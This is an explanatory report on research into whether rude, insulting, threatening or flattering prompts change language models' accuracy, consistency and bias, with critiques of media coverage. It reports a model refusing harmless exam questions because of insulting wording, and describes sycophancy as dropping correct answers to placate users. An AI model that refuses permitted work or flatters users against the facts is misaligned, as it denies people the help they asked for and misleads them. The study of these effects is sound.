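# Rude and Hostile Prompts and the Reliability of Frontier Language Models

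## What is a rude prompt, and what does reliability mean?

A large language model is a program that writes text by continuing the text it receives. A prompt is the text a person sends it, such as a question, an instruction or code to repair. Many people write rude prompts, in which they insult the model, swear at it, or threaten it when it gets something wrong. Researchers have tested whether this makes the answers worse, and they disagree. Most of the published tests used small or older commercial models, and few used frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time, so it matters which model each result comes from.

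A typical experiment asks a model the same question in several tones. *Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2026) includes this sample question: Jake gives half his money to his brother, spends $5 and has $10 left. Did he start with $10, $20, $30 or $40? (The answer is $30.) A neutral version of the prompt contains only the question. An insulting version adds a sentence before it, such as "I know you are not smart, but try this." A threatening version might begin with "If you don't get this question right, I will destroy you." The added sentence is called a prefix, and each version of the prompt is called a tone condition.

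Everything after the prefix stays the same, including the order of the four options. The model, its settings and the instruction on how to answer also stay the same, which for this question is to give a single letter and no explanation. Each prompt starts afresh, so an insult in one cannot affect the answer to the next.

The prefix must not change the task either. *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write the emotional opening sentences and barred it from changing the question's numbers, entities, scope, difficulty or facts. Length is harder to control. If the neutral version has no prefix, the hostile version is also longer, and any difference in the results could come from the insult or from the extra words. *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Dobariya, 2026) therefore gave the neutral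 version a bland prefix and kept all seven prefixes between 18 and 25 words.

The main question is whether hostility changes the result when the task stays the same and, if so, for which models, on which tasks and by how much.

### Kinds of hostility

"Rude" covers many kinds of behaviour, and studies often mix them. Linguists had classified these behaviours before anyone tested them on chatbots. Lancaster University's *Strategies* sets out a taxonomy that Jonathan Culpeper first published in 1996. It is based on the idea of "face", the image of themselves that people want others to respect. Most of the hostile prompts in the experiments fit into this taxonomy.

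The mildest case is a blunt prompt, such as "Explain quantum entanglement." Culpeper counts a bare command like this as impolite only where the listener's face matters in the situation, and it is debatable whether that applies to software. *No Universal Courtesy* (Mehta, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) puts bare commands in a separate category from impolite prompts. Kumar and Dobariya's "rude" prefix, by contrast, is a curt order: "Do not waste my time or give any extra text." It is unfriendly, but also an instruction about the length of the answer.

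An insult attacks the recipient's worth or ability. Mehta and colleagues divide insults into challenges ("Seriously? You don't already know how quantum entanglement works?") and condescension ("You probably do not even understand quantum entanglement, but explain it anyway"). Profanity is separate, since a prompt can contain a swear word without insulting anyone (*Fix this damn loop*) or be insulting without one (*a child could do this*). *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) includes instructions for labelling abusive text that make the same distinction, labelling obscene wording and contempt independently. The instructions reserve the label "threat" for text that expresses, warns of or advocates harm, which excludes anger alone and remarks that someone deserves to suffer. In prompts to a chatbot, the threat is usually deletion or shutdown.

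Sarcasm is hard to study because the words can all be pleasant. *The Mask of Civility* (2026) defines mock politeness as polite wording that the listener understands as impolite because the words clash with the situation or with each other. For example, "Another triumph from the genius machine" reads as a compliment unless the reader knows that the program has just crashed. In *Impact of User Tonalities on Coding AI Model Performance and Behavior*, Jagannathan and Mirchandani (2026) treat sarcastic, rude and threatening prompts as three separate tone conditions, so readers can see whether they have similar effects.

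Some prompts express anger over an earlier mistake, probably the kind of anger most users would recognise in themselves. *Are Current Task-oriented Dialogue Systems Able to Satisfy Impolite Users?* (2022) gives an example from an older-generation taxi-booking system. The system confirms the taxi, and the user snaps that it has left out the contact number and the type of car. The message is hostile, but it also identifies exactly what is missing. A fair test would compare it with a calm complaint that has the same content. Zhao and colleagues' anger condition differs because, in one of their tests, the prefix is only "I am extremely angry", which describes the user without accusing the model of anything.

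Studies also differ in how they decide how rude a prompt is. For *Should We Respect LLMs?*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024) wrote prompts at eight levels of politeness in English, Chinese and Japanese, and asked native speakers to rank them. Kumar and Dobariya assigned the labels themselves and ran a rough check with VADER, a program that rates the sentiment of words on a scale from −1 to +1. VADER scores their "very rude" prefix, which begins "Are you completely stupid?", at −0.10 and the curt order about wasting time at −0.09. Few readers would call those two equally hostile, so a word-based score is weak support for a label. Human judgement also has limits. Culpeper warns that name-calling between friends can be banter, and a model that receives one isolated sentence has no such context to judge by.

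Disagreement is one of two other things that look like rudeness but need separate treatment. A user who replies "Are you sure?" is being civil, yet the reply presses the model to change its answer in a way that an insult before the question does not. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) uses follow-up challenges like this, some of which name a particular wrong answer. They range from a mild "But isn't the answer" to a brusque "Correct yourself immediately." The brusque one combines a harsh tone with a false claim, so if the model changes its answer, the tone may have had little to do with it.

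The other is jailbreaking, the attempt to get forbidden content out of a model, such as instructions for a weapon. Some of these attempts use threats, but the developer wants the model to refuse, so a refusal counts as success. Mehta and colleagues removed hate speech, slurs and requests for harmful content from their prompts so that they could study tone without the effects of safety filters. Refusing a harmless question, such as how much money Jake had, would be a failure under any tone.

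### Why the same prompt can get different answers

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token and draws one at random according to those probabilities, so the same prompt can get different answers. Each answer to a prompt is called a trial. Researchers run repeated trials of the same prompt to see how much the answers vary when the tone stays the same.

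Temperature is the setting that controls how adventurous the draw is. If token *i* has score *z*ᵢ and the temperature is *T*, its probability is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

where the sum runs over all the candidate tokens. Suppose only two candidates are in play for Jake's question, the letters C and B, and C's score is higher by 1. At a temperature of 1 the model writes C about 73% of the time. At 0.5 that rises to 88%, and at 2 it falls to 62%. As the temperature approaches 0, C wins every time. The formula has no meaning at exactly 0, so by convention that setting tells the program to take the top-scoring token.

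The example also shows how a prefix could matter. The scores depend on the whole prompt, including the insult. A small shift in the scores doesn't change the answer when C leads by a wide margin, but when C and B are nearly level, almost any change of wording might, and a polite one could do so as easily as a rude one.

Temperature 0 should give the same answer every time, but in practice it often doesn't. Willison (2025) quotes an analysis by the company Thinking Machines Lab that attributes this mostly to server load. Providers process many users' requests together in batches, and the batch size changes with traffic. That can change the order in which the hardware adds up long lists of rounded numbers, and so the last decimals of the tokens' scores. This usually does no harm, but when two tokens are almost tied, a different one gets the highest score, and the rest of the answer builds on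 it. Kumar and Dobariya are right to describe their temperature-0 runs as "deterministic or near-deterministic."

Many newer models no longer let experimenters set the temperature. Kumar and Dobariya had to leave ChatGPT-5-nano at its default temperature. GPT-5 mini accepts only the default value of 1, according to an error message in *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 5 ignore the setting, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* and *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. With only one trial per prompt, experimenters cannot separate the effect of an insult from random variation in the answers of models like these.

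### What "less reliable" can mean

Most studies report accuracy, the share of answers that are correct, which doesn't show how consistent a model is over repeated trials. A model that scores 80% on ten questions with ten trials each may get eight questions right every time and two wrong every time, or it may get every question right in eight trials out of ten. Asking again is useless in the first case, but in the second, a user who asks several times and takes the most common answer will nearly always be right. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Science Report 1*, argue that there is no single standard for whether a model "passes" a test, and that the right one depends on what the user needs the model for. Hostile prompts could make a model's answers less consistent without changing its average accuracy.

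A model can also fail by refusing to answer. Yin and colleagues expected that very disrespectful prompts might cause refusals, so they made refusal a fourth outcome when they asked models to judge sentences as positive, neutral or negative. Unless someone counts refusals separately, an ordinary multiple-choice test scores them as wrong answers, and a drop in accuracy caused by refusals looks like a loss of ability.

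The model may also ignore the answer format. It might answer the insulting version of Jake's question with *There is no need for that, but the answer is C.* Yin and colleagues accept an answer if the correct choice appears anywhere in the text, so they would mark this one right, but they could also pass a rambling answer that mentions all four letters. The rule they attribute to HELM, a widely used suite of model tests, checks only the first token and would mark the answer wrong. Kumar and Dobariya record how often their program extracted an answer and log errors separately from accuracy, which makes formatting failures visible.

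Changes in length and agreeableness may or may not be faults. A longer answer costs more, because providers charge by the token, but its length doesn't make it less correct. Agreeableness becomes a fault when it turns into sycophancy, which *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes as agreeing with and flattering users even when this makes answers less correct. A coding assistant can apologise to an angry user and still deliver working code, with no loss of reliability. If it drops a correct objection to placate the user, it has become less reliable, even if a test of isolated questions would never show it. Jagannathan and Mirchandani track correctness, adherence, sycophancy and defensiveness separately for this sort of work.

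"Less reliable" can reasonably mean lower accuracy, less consistent answers, more refusals of harmless requests, or more answers in an unusable format. Changes in length or manner count only when they make the result worse.

### Reading a difference between two tones

In this report, degradation means the neutral score minus the hostile score, in percentage points. If a model gets 80 of 100 questions right in the neutral condition and 76 right after an insult, the degradation is 4 percentage points. This is a relative drop of 5 percent, since 4 is 5 percent of 80. Negative degradation means the model did better with hostile prompts.

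Because both tones used the same questions, the researcher can make a paired comparison, checking question by question which answers changed. Suppose the model got 74 questions right under both tones and 18 wrong under both. Those 92 questions don't show which tone is better. Any evidence against rudeness comes from the other eight, of which the model got six right only in the neutral condition and two right only after the insult. Pairing keeps question difficulty out of the comparison, since a hard question is equally hard for both tones. *Sticks and Stones*, by Joshi, Sharma and colleagues, criticises behavioural claims about language models that rest on tests without this control.

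A confidence interval gives a range around the measured difference to allow for chance. For the 4-point drop, a standard calculation gives a 95% confidence interval from about a 1.5-point gain to a 9.5-point drop. If researchers repeated the experiment many times with fresh questions of the same sort and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true difference. This interval is compatible with serious harm from the insult, no effect, or a slight benefit. It accounts only for chance in the selection of questions, so the result may not hold for another model or a different kind of task.

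The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as lopsided as the one observed if tone makes no difference. Under that assumption, each of the eight changed questions is a coin toss. Eight tosses split six to two, or more unevenly, about 29% of the time, so the p-value is 0.29 and the 4-point drop is weak evidence that tone matters. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05. This does not mean that the effect has a 95% chance of being real, or that it is large enough to matter. A study that compares six tones with neutral has six chances to produce a p-value below 0.05 by chance, so Dobariya and Kumar apply a correction that makes the threshold stricter.

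## Where do the claims that rudeness hurts or helps come from?

The claim that rudeness makes a chatbot's answers worse comes mostly from a 2024 paper by Yin and colleagues, and the claim that it improves them comes from a short paper that Dobariya and Kumar posted in October 2025. The two papers tested different models on different questions, and both abstracts overstate the results. In February 2026 Dobariya and Kumar repeated their test and did not find the pattern that had made the news.

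### Eight levels of politeness in three languages

Yin and colleagues expected language models to mirror people, who are less willing to help someone who insults them. They predicted that rude prompts would lead to more mistakes, stronger bias and missing information, and that the best level of politeness would differ between languages. Two of the researchers wrote prompts at four levels of politeness in English, Chinese and Japanese, and native speakers added intermediate levels, for a total of eight.

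In these prompts the tone is part of the instruction, not a prefix. For exam questions, the level 8 prompt begins "Could you please answer the question below?" and tells the model that it need not give reasons. Level 4 is a plain command. Level 1 begins "Answer these question you scum bag!" and hints at punishment if the model gives any reasons. Each task has only one wording per level, so a low score at level 1 could come from that particular wording rather than from its rudeness.

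For the main English test, Yin and colleagues took 5,700 four-option exam questions from MMLU, a collection covering 57 subjects. They gave these questions to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and to the chat version of Meta's Llama 2 70B. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Level | Prompt begins | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 70B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (politest) | Could you please answer | 60.02 | 55.11 | 75.82 |
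| 7 | Could you please answer | 58.32 | 55.26 | 78.74 |
| 6 | Can you please answer | 57.96 | 52.23 | 78.56 |
| 5 | Please answer | 58.07 | 50.82 | 78.21 |
| 4 | Answer | 57.86 | 51.74 | 79.09 |
| 3 | You are required to answer | 59.44 | 49.02 | 73.86 |
| 2 | You answer | 57.14 | 51.28 | 76.56 |
| 1 (rudest) | Answer […] you scum bag! | 51.93 | 28.44 | 76.47 |

If level 4 counts as neutral, the rudest prompt (level 1, which uses the words "scum bag") lowered scores by 5.9 percentage points for GPT-3.5, 23.3 for Llama 2 and 2.6 for GPT-4. Yin and colleagues write in their abstract that "impolite prompts often result in poor performance", and the rudest prompt clearly did for the two weaker models. But GPT-3.5 had its second-best score at level 3, a stern demand, and its scores at levels 2 to 8 all lie within three points of each other, so only the level 1 prompt lowered its score much.

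GPT-4 did slightly better at the rudest level (76.47%) than at the politest (75.82%), a difference of about 37 questions out of 5,700. Its lowest score came at level 3, which contains no insult. Rudeness did make some difference, since GPT-4 did significantly worse with the rudest prompt than with several politer ones in Yin and colleagues' tests. But its scores do not follow the order of politeness, and Yin and colleagues suggest that tone may matter less in advanced models.

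Llama 2's score of 28.44% is close to the 25% expected from blind guessing. The model may often have declined to answer, so the low score doesn't necessarily show a loss of ability. In one refusal quoted in the paper, Llama 2 apologises and explains that it cannot answer questions containing threats or derogatory terms. GPT-3.5 also refused some questions. The paper gives examples of refusals on the exam questions but no total, so how much of the drop they caused is unknown.

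A comparison with Llama 2's base model supports the same conclusion. A base model has learned to continue text but hasn't had the further training that turns it into an assistant, which includes learning from people's ratings of its answers. The base model's score fell only from 52.32% at level 4 to 51.19% at level 1. The paper concludes that this further training is the main source of the model's sensitivity to politeness. The base model needed altered prompts to give usable answers, so the comparison isn't exact, but the difference between its 1.1-point drop and the assistant version's 23.3-point drop is too large to dismiss for that reason.

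The OpenAI models also scored lower at level 1 than at level 4 in the other languages. On JMMLU, a Japanese version of the test that Yin and colleagues built with translators and teachers, the drop was 5.7 points for GPT-3.5 and 2.4 for GPT-4. On C-Eval, a Chinese exam collection, the drops were 3.8 and 0.7 points, though the maximum score was below 100 because only part of the test counted. Politeness did not always help. In Japanese, GPT-3.5 scored highest at level 2, a brusque order, and in Chinese it scored lower at level 8 than at any level except the rudest. ChatGLM3, a small Chinese model, scored slightly higher at level 1 than at level 4.

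### Bias and summaries

The bias test gives a stronger reason to worry about GPT-4. Yin and colleagues used pairs of sentences that differ only in a word such as "old" or "young", and asked the model to rate each sentence as positive, neutral or negative. Their bias index is the percentage of pairs in which the two sentences got different ratings:

bias index = 100 × (pairs with different ratings) / (all pairs)

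In Chinese, GPT-4's index for age rose from 9.1 at level 4 to 30.7 at level 1. For appearance it rose from 14.6 to 31.2, and for sexual orientation from 10.6 to 28.6. In Japanese, where the test covered only gender, the index rose from 16.9 to 32.2. In English, no category changed by more than about 5 points.

The difference between languages may come partly from the prompts. The rudest Chinese prompt threatens the model with death if it writes anything beyond the rating, while the English one only implies consequences. The native speakers who ranked the prompts also agreed far more closely that the Chinese one was the rudest. Its average rank was 1.07, where 1 is the rudest, compared with 2.00 for the English one.

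The index counts any disagreement within a pair, whether or not prejudice caused it. If a hostile prompt makes the ratings more erratic, the index rises even when the model has no consistent preference for young people over old. Refusals also distort the index, because two refusals count as agreement. GPT-3.5 often refused to rate either sentence after the rudest English prompt (level 1), where the paper calls it "practically unusable". Its index for gender therefore looked better at level 1 (25.6) than at level 4 (31.0). GPT-4 rarely refused in English. Its higher scores in Chinese and Japanese are evidence that the rudest prompts made it less consistent, but weaker evidence that they made it more prejudiced.

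Rudeness had little effect on summaries of English news articles. The prompts asked for two or three sentences on each of 500 articles, and the results were compared with reference summaries using measures that include ROUGE-L, which scores the overlap in wording. GPT-4 scored 21.0 at level 4 and 21.8 at level 1, and the other two models' scores changed by less than half a point. The rudest prompt did more harm in Japanese, where GPT-3.5's score fell from 24.3 to 22.0 and its summaries grew from about 125 characters to 188 despite the prompt's threat against writing too much.

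The 2024 paper therefore supports a narrower claim than people usually take from it. Extreme insults lowered the scores of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on exam questions, while GPT-4's scores fell far less. GPT-4's clearest problem was inconsistent ratings in Chinese and Japanese, but this finding drew much less attention than the general advice to be polite.

### Fifty questions for GPT-4o

Dobariya and Kumar, at Pennsylvania State University, tested that advice on a newer model, GPT-4o. They used ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, which searches the web before it writes, to produce 50 multiple-choice questions. ChatGPT also wrote the answer key. The questions, which include the one about Jake's money, cover subjects such as mathematics, science and history, and many need several steps of reasoning.

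The study tested five tones. Neutral prompts had no prefix, and each of the other tones had several possible prefixes. A very polite prompt might open with "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?" and a polite one with "Could you please solve this problem". One of the rude prefixes was "If you're not completely clueless, answer this", and a very rude prompt could begin with "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?"

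Every prompt also told GPT-4o to forget the session so far and to give one letter with no explanation, so the model could not write out its working, even on questions that needed it. Over ten runs of the whole test in each tone, average accuracy was 80.8% for very polite prompts, 81.4% for polite, 82.2% for neutral, 82.8% for rude and 84.8% for very rude.

The rise is steady, but the steps are small. Each question on a 50-question test is worth two percentage points, so the four-point gap between very polite and very rude prompts equals two questions, and the 2.6-point gap between neutral and very rude prompts equals a little over one. Over ten runs, the model gave 411 correct answers out of 500 after neutral prompts and 414 after rude ones. Every very polite run scored 80% or 82%, and at least one very rude run also scored 82%.

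Dobariya and Kumar found statistically significant differences between eight of the ten pairs of tones, but their tests compared repeated runs of the same 50 questions, so they don't show that the result would hold for other questions. In the abstract, they write that impolite prompts "consistently outperformed polite ones" and suggest that newer models may respond differently from older ones.

Their discussion is more careful. They call the experiments preliminary and note that GPT-4 had also scored slightly higher at the rudest level than at the politest in the 2024 paper, so their own results were "not entirely out of line" with it. They also point out that their insults were milder. "You poor creature" is condescending, but much less hostile than "scum bag" followed by a threat. The two papers contradict each other less directly than their abstracts suggest, because the serious drops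 in score in 2024 came from other models and a harsher prompt.

### The rerun in February 2026

In a longer paper published in May 2026, Dobariya and Kumar report rerunning the same 50 questions on GPT-4o and adding three inexpensive commercial models: ChatGPT-5-nano from OpenAI, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite from Google. They again ran each tone ten times. The first row of the table repeats the 2025 result for comparison.

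| Model and test | Very polite | Polite | Neutral | Rude | Very rude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 2025 paper | 80.8 | 81.4 | 82.2 | 82.8 | 84.8 |
| GPT-4o, February 2026 | 82.2 | 81.8 | 80.4 | 80.6 | 82.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, February 2026 | 90 | 88 | 84 | 90 | 92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, February 2026 | 99.2 | 97.2 | 98 | 98.8 | 98 |
| ChatGPT-5-nano, February 2026 | 99.5 | 99.6 | 99.6 | 99.2 | 99.6 |

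In the rerun, GPT-4o's accuracy no longer rose with rudeness. Neutral prompts now scored lowest, and very rude prompts beat very polite ones by only 0.4 points, or one answer in 250, down from 4 points in the first paper. Very rude prompts still beat neutral ones, by 2.2 points compared with 2.6 in the first paper, but very polite prompts now did too, so the gain over neutral was not specific to rudeness.

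The rude and very rude scores also each fell by 2.2 points between the two tests, which is as large as the whole spread between tones in the rerun. OpenAI may have changed the model between tests, or the drop may be due to chance. Either way, a user could not have relied on the 2025 ranking a few months later. The authors now attribute GPT-4o's range to noise, although they still find significant differences between neutral and each of the two extremes.

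Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had the largest range, from 84% for neutral prompts to 92% for very rude ones, a gap of four questions. The model gave the same results in all ten runs, so the comparison amounts to a single pass through 50 questions. Even if only four answers changed and all four favoured the very rude prompt, the coin-toss calculation gives a p-value of 0.125. If other answers changed in both directions and cancelled out, the p-value would be higher. Politeness helped here too, with very polite prompts beating neutral ones by three questions.

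The remaining two models got nearly everything right in every tone. Their high scores suggest that ChatGPT's answer key contains few errors, but they also leave almost no room for tone to show an effect (a ceiling effect). The 50 questions are therefore too easy to confirm Dobariya and Kumar's suggestion that more advanced models are "impervious to tones". In the same paper, ChatGPT-5-nano lost 11 points under threats on a harder set of 570 questions.

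### From a small test to general advice

Bordoloi (2025), in *Don't Mind Your Language with AI*, wrote that the October 2025 paper had gone viral and that the truth was more complicated than "clickbait headlines". A few months earlier, he had advised his readers to be polite, based on the research available then. Scientific American had given the same advice in the title of *Please Be Polite to ChatGPT*.

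Most of the new headlines gave the direction of the result but not its size. They included Live Science's *Being mean to ChatGPT increases its accuracy* and Newser's *Rude Prompts May Make ChatGPT Smarter* (2025), which drew on the Live Science article. NDTV's *Being Rude To ChatGPT May Make It Smarter* used nearly the same words. Vice's *AI Chatbots Give You Better Answers When You’re Mean to Them* was the broadest, extending a result for one model to chatbots in general, although the article itself names GPT-4o and the 50 questions.

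Dobariya and Kumar acknowledged that their study used few questions, relied on GPT-4o, tested only multiple choice and represented politeness and rudeness with a narrow set of phrases. They also wrote that they did not advocate hostile interfaces, and asked for ways to get the same gains without insults. Several articles did report these limits further down. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in Fortune's *Being mean to ChatGPT can boost its accuracy*, mentions the small sample, the single model and the possibility that more advanced models would ignore tone. Kumar told him that if small changes of wording can alter the answers, there is some value in giving software structured input instead of conversation.

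Other accounts added claims that the experiment could not support. Windows Central reported that rude prompts seem to make chatbots less prone to hallucination (inventing facts), but the experiment recorded only which of four letters the model chose. Live Science named GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 as the models in the 2024 paper, then quoted scores of 76.47% and 75.82% without mentioning that they belong to GPT-4. A reader would conclude that the weaker models had done better when insulted, but they had done much worse.

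In *The Politeness Paradox*, published on the website of the United Nations University's computing centre, Chong (2025) called the benefit "Clear, Consistent, Monotonic" and also explained that it came to about two extra correct answers. "Monotonic" means that accuracy rose at every step from polite to rude, which did not happen in the rerun. Chong also treated the gain from polite to neutral as support for the pattern, but that gain was 0.8 points, less than half a question, and in February 2026 neutral prompts did worse than polite ones.

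Later coverage was mixed. A BBC article called much of the evidence on small changes to prompts "conflicting and inconclusive" and said the finding in favour of rudeness came from a small test of an earlier version of ChatGPT. In November 2026, nine months after the rerun, Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote about the finding again for Fortune, under a headline that again began "Being mean to ChatGPT can boost its accuracy". The article cites the 2025 figures as evidence, adds newer findings about computing costs, and notes that GPT-4o is no longer available to most users.

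OpenAI (2026) removed the model from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, the same month as the rerun. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, developers could still send it prompts from their own programs through the API. Dobariya and Kumar had used the API for their tests. Someone who is rude to ChatGPT today is therefore using a different model from the one behind the headlines.

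## Do hostile prompts lower scores on larger multiple-choice tests?

Rude prompts did not generally lower scores on larger tests. Insults usually changed scores by less than two percentage points, although some models' scores fell by three or four. Threats lowered the scores of two inexpensive models much more. Most of the evidence comes from three studies that used between 298 and 1,446 questions, compared with 50 in the test that made headlines.

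### Insults on 1,446 exam questions

Cai, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, tested three small or mid-sized models: OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Meta's Llama 4 Scout. The questions came from six subjects in MMLU, the exam collection that Yin and colleagues had used. They used every question in the test set for five subjects and a random sample of 500 out of 1,534 for the sixth, professional law.

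They borrowed two prefixes from the October 2025 paper, the very polite "Would you be so kind" and the very rude "You poor creature". Neutral prompts had no prefix. As in that paper, the model had to answer with a single letter and no explanation. The table shows how far scores dropped in each subject under very rude prompts, in percentage points.

| Subject | Questions | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Llama 4 Scout |
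|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomy | 135 | 1.73 | 0.74 | 0.25 |
| Astronomy | 152 | 1.10 | 1.75 | 0.66 |
| College biology | 144 | 1.39 | 0 | 1.39 |
| US history | 204 | 0.65 | 0 | 0 |
| Philosophy | 311 | 3.11 | −0.42 | 3.22 |
| Professional law | 500 | 0 | −0.67 | 1.93 |

Models scored lower with very rude prompts in 12 of the 18 comparisons, higher in two, and the same in four. Only three of the differences are statistically significant. In philosophy, GPT-4o mini lost 3.11 points (95% confidence interval 0.81 to 5.41) and Llama 4 Scout lost 3.22 (0.87 to 5.56), or about ten questions each. Llama also lost 1.93 points in law (0.06 to 3.80). Cai and colleagues found no significant difference for Gemini in any subject, whichever two tones they compared.

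Those three results are weaker than they look. With 18 comparisons, about one should be significant by chance even if tone makes no difference, and Cai and colleagues did not adjust for this. The intervals imply p-values of about 0.008 and 0.007 for philosophy and 0.04 for law. The simplest correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by 18, which gives about 0.003, and none of the three results would pass. Two models from different companies lost about the same amount in philosophy, which is some evidence of a real effect. But both answered the same 311 questions, so something peculiar to those questions could have affected both.

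In philosophy, very polite prompts also scored below neutral ones, by 2.14 points for GPT-4o mini (a significant difference) and 1.39 for Llama (not significant). Very rude prompts scored only 0.96 points below very polite ones for GPT-4o mini and 1.82 below for Llama, and neither gap is significant. Much of the loss may therefore come from putting any sentence, rude or polite, in front of the question.

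Cai and colleagues conclude that tone matters more in the humanities than in the sciences. Philosophy scores fit that conclusion, but US history scores barely changed, and most differences were not significant once the researchers pooled the subjects in each domain.

The paper's results table also contains errors. The formula for the confidence intervals adds and subtracts the same margin, so each interval should be centred on its difference, but four of the 54 are not. For Llama in anatomy, for example, the table lists very polite prompts as 1.73 points ahead of very rude ones, with an interval from −3.25 to 3.75. The correct difference is 0.25, the centre of that interval, because elsewhere in the table very polite and neutral prompts tied in anatomy and neutral prompts led very rude ones by 0.25. The other three errors (GPT-4o mini in anatomy and astronomy, Llama in biology) look like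 similar mistakes, two of them involving a wrong sign. None of the four affects a comparison between neutral and rude prompts or a significant result.

The paper reports ten runs of every prompt, but the printed results probably come from three. Ten runs of 500 law questions make 5,000 answers, so any difference between two tones must be a multiple of 0.02 points, and 1.93 is not. Three runs make 1,500 answers, and 29 of those are 1.93%. All the other law figures fit three runs too. The discrepancy is less serious than it appears because the width of the intervals depends heavily on the number of questions, which more runs would not increase.

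### Threats on 570 questions

For the larger test in their May 2026 paper, Dobariya and Kumar gave the same four models 570 questions from MMLU, ten from each subject. They kept their five earlier tones and added two extreme ones, one flattering and one threatening. The flattering prefixes include "You are the greatest of inventions humans have ever developed." The threatening prefixes promise to destroy the model, and one also calls it "the worst of all scumbags", so this condition mixes threats with insults. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers over ten runs.

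| Tone | GPT-4o | ChatGPT-5-nano | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 80.8 | 78.1 | 89.8 | 60.5 |
| Very polite | 81.0 | 80.3 | 90.0 | 72.6 |
| Polite | 81.0 | 81.1 | 89.9 | 73.0 |
| Neutral | 81.3 | 82.4 | 89.4 | 70.9 |
| Rude | 81.0 | 79.8 | 90.3 | 72.5 |
| Very rude | 81.2 | 78.0 | 90.0 | 67.0 |
| Threatening | 79.3 | 71.2 | 90.7 | 64.2 |

Threats lowered ChatGPT-5-nano's score the most, from 82.4% to 71.2%, or about 63 fewer correct answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite fell from 70.9% to 64.2%, or 38 fewer correct answers. GPT-4o lost about two points, and Gemini 2.5 Flash gained 1.3.

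Insults without threats had a smaller effect. Very rude prompts lowered ChatGPT-5-nano's score by 4.4 points and Flash Lite's by 3.9, while GPT-4o's fell by 0.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose by 0.6. The milder "rude" prompts lowered ChatGPT-5-nano's score by 2.6 points, but Flash Lite scored 1.6 points higher with them than with neutral prompts. On similar questions, someone who mocks one of these models without threatening it should expect its score to fall by at most four or five points, with no noticeable drop for GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Flash.

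For three of the models, Dobariya and Kumar's significance tests are again weak because they compare repeated runs of the same questions. ChatGPT-5-nano's loss under threats is too large for this to matter much. Even if the threats had changed whether the model was right on all 570 questions, with each change equally likely to be a gain or a loss, a net difference as large as 63 questions would occur less than 1% of the time. It would be rarer if fewer answers had changed. The gain for Gemini 2.5 Flash is much less certain, because it amounts to only seven or eight questions and the paper gives no question-by-question test for it.

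Flash Lite again gave nearly identical answers in every run, so Dobariya and Kumar compared its answers question by question, using the same kind of coin-toss calculation and correcting for the number of tones. The drops in score under threatening and very rude prompts both remained significant (corrected p = 0.015 for very rude prompts). The result for very rude prompts is better evidence that plain insults lower a particular model's scores than anything Cai and colleagues found.

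However, Flash Lite scored lowest after flattery, not threats. Its 60.5% with sycophantic prefixes was more than ten points below neutral. ChatGPT-5-nano did about as badly with flattery (78.1%) as with the strongest insults (78.0%). Both models seem to have trouble with emotionally extreme prefixes in general. The mere presence of a prefix doesn't explain Flash Lite's losses, because it scored slightly above neutral with polite prefixes.

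Dobariya and Kumar suggest that ChatGPT-5-nano treats threats as possible jailbreaks and diverts effort from the answer to safety checks. They call their account of how models react to tone speculative, and they cannot check it without access to the model's internal workings. A simpler possibility is that the model sometimes refused or gave an answer that their program could not read. They report no counts of either, so the 11-point drop may partly reflect missing answers, as Llama 2's collapse did in 2024. The drop also depends on the set-up. In Kumar and Dobariya's July 2026 test, which used new prefixes and step-by-step reasoning, ChatGPT-5-nano scored 86.4% in the neutral condition and 86.9% under threat.

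### Threats, tips and an email about shutdown

Google co-founder Sergey Brin has said that "models tend to do better if you threaten them". Researchers at the Wharton School tested this idea on harder questions and found that neither threats nor offers of money reliably changed accuracy (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025, *I’ll pay you or I’ll kill you — but will you care?*).

The models tested were Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and o4-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. One test was GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People with a PhD in the subject score about 65% on it. The other test used 100 engineering questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question, so random guessing scores 10%.

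Each question appeared in a baseline version and eight variations. Three were one-line threats to punch the model, report it to HR or kick a puppy. Two offered tips, one of a thousand dollars and the other of a trillion dollars. One said that the answer was very important to the user's career. Another told the model that it needed money for its mother's cancer treatment, that its predecessor "was killed for not validating their work", and that it could earn a billion dollars. In the last, an email, "Dan" asked "Ethan" to submit the question to the model and warned that the model would be shut down and replaced if it failed any of 100 trials.

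Meincke and colleagues ran every version of every question 25 times at a temperature of 1. That produced 4,950 answers for each model and prompt on GPQA and 2,500 on MMLU-Pro.

With five models and eight variations, there were 40 comparisons with the baseline on each test. Five were significant on GPQA and ten on MMLU-Pro, while chance alone would produce about two on each. The two Gemini models accounted for 14 of the 15 significant results, and o4-mini for the other. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini showed no significant change on either test. Most of the effects were small, and some raised scores while others lowered them.

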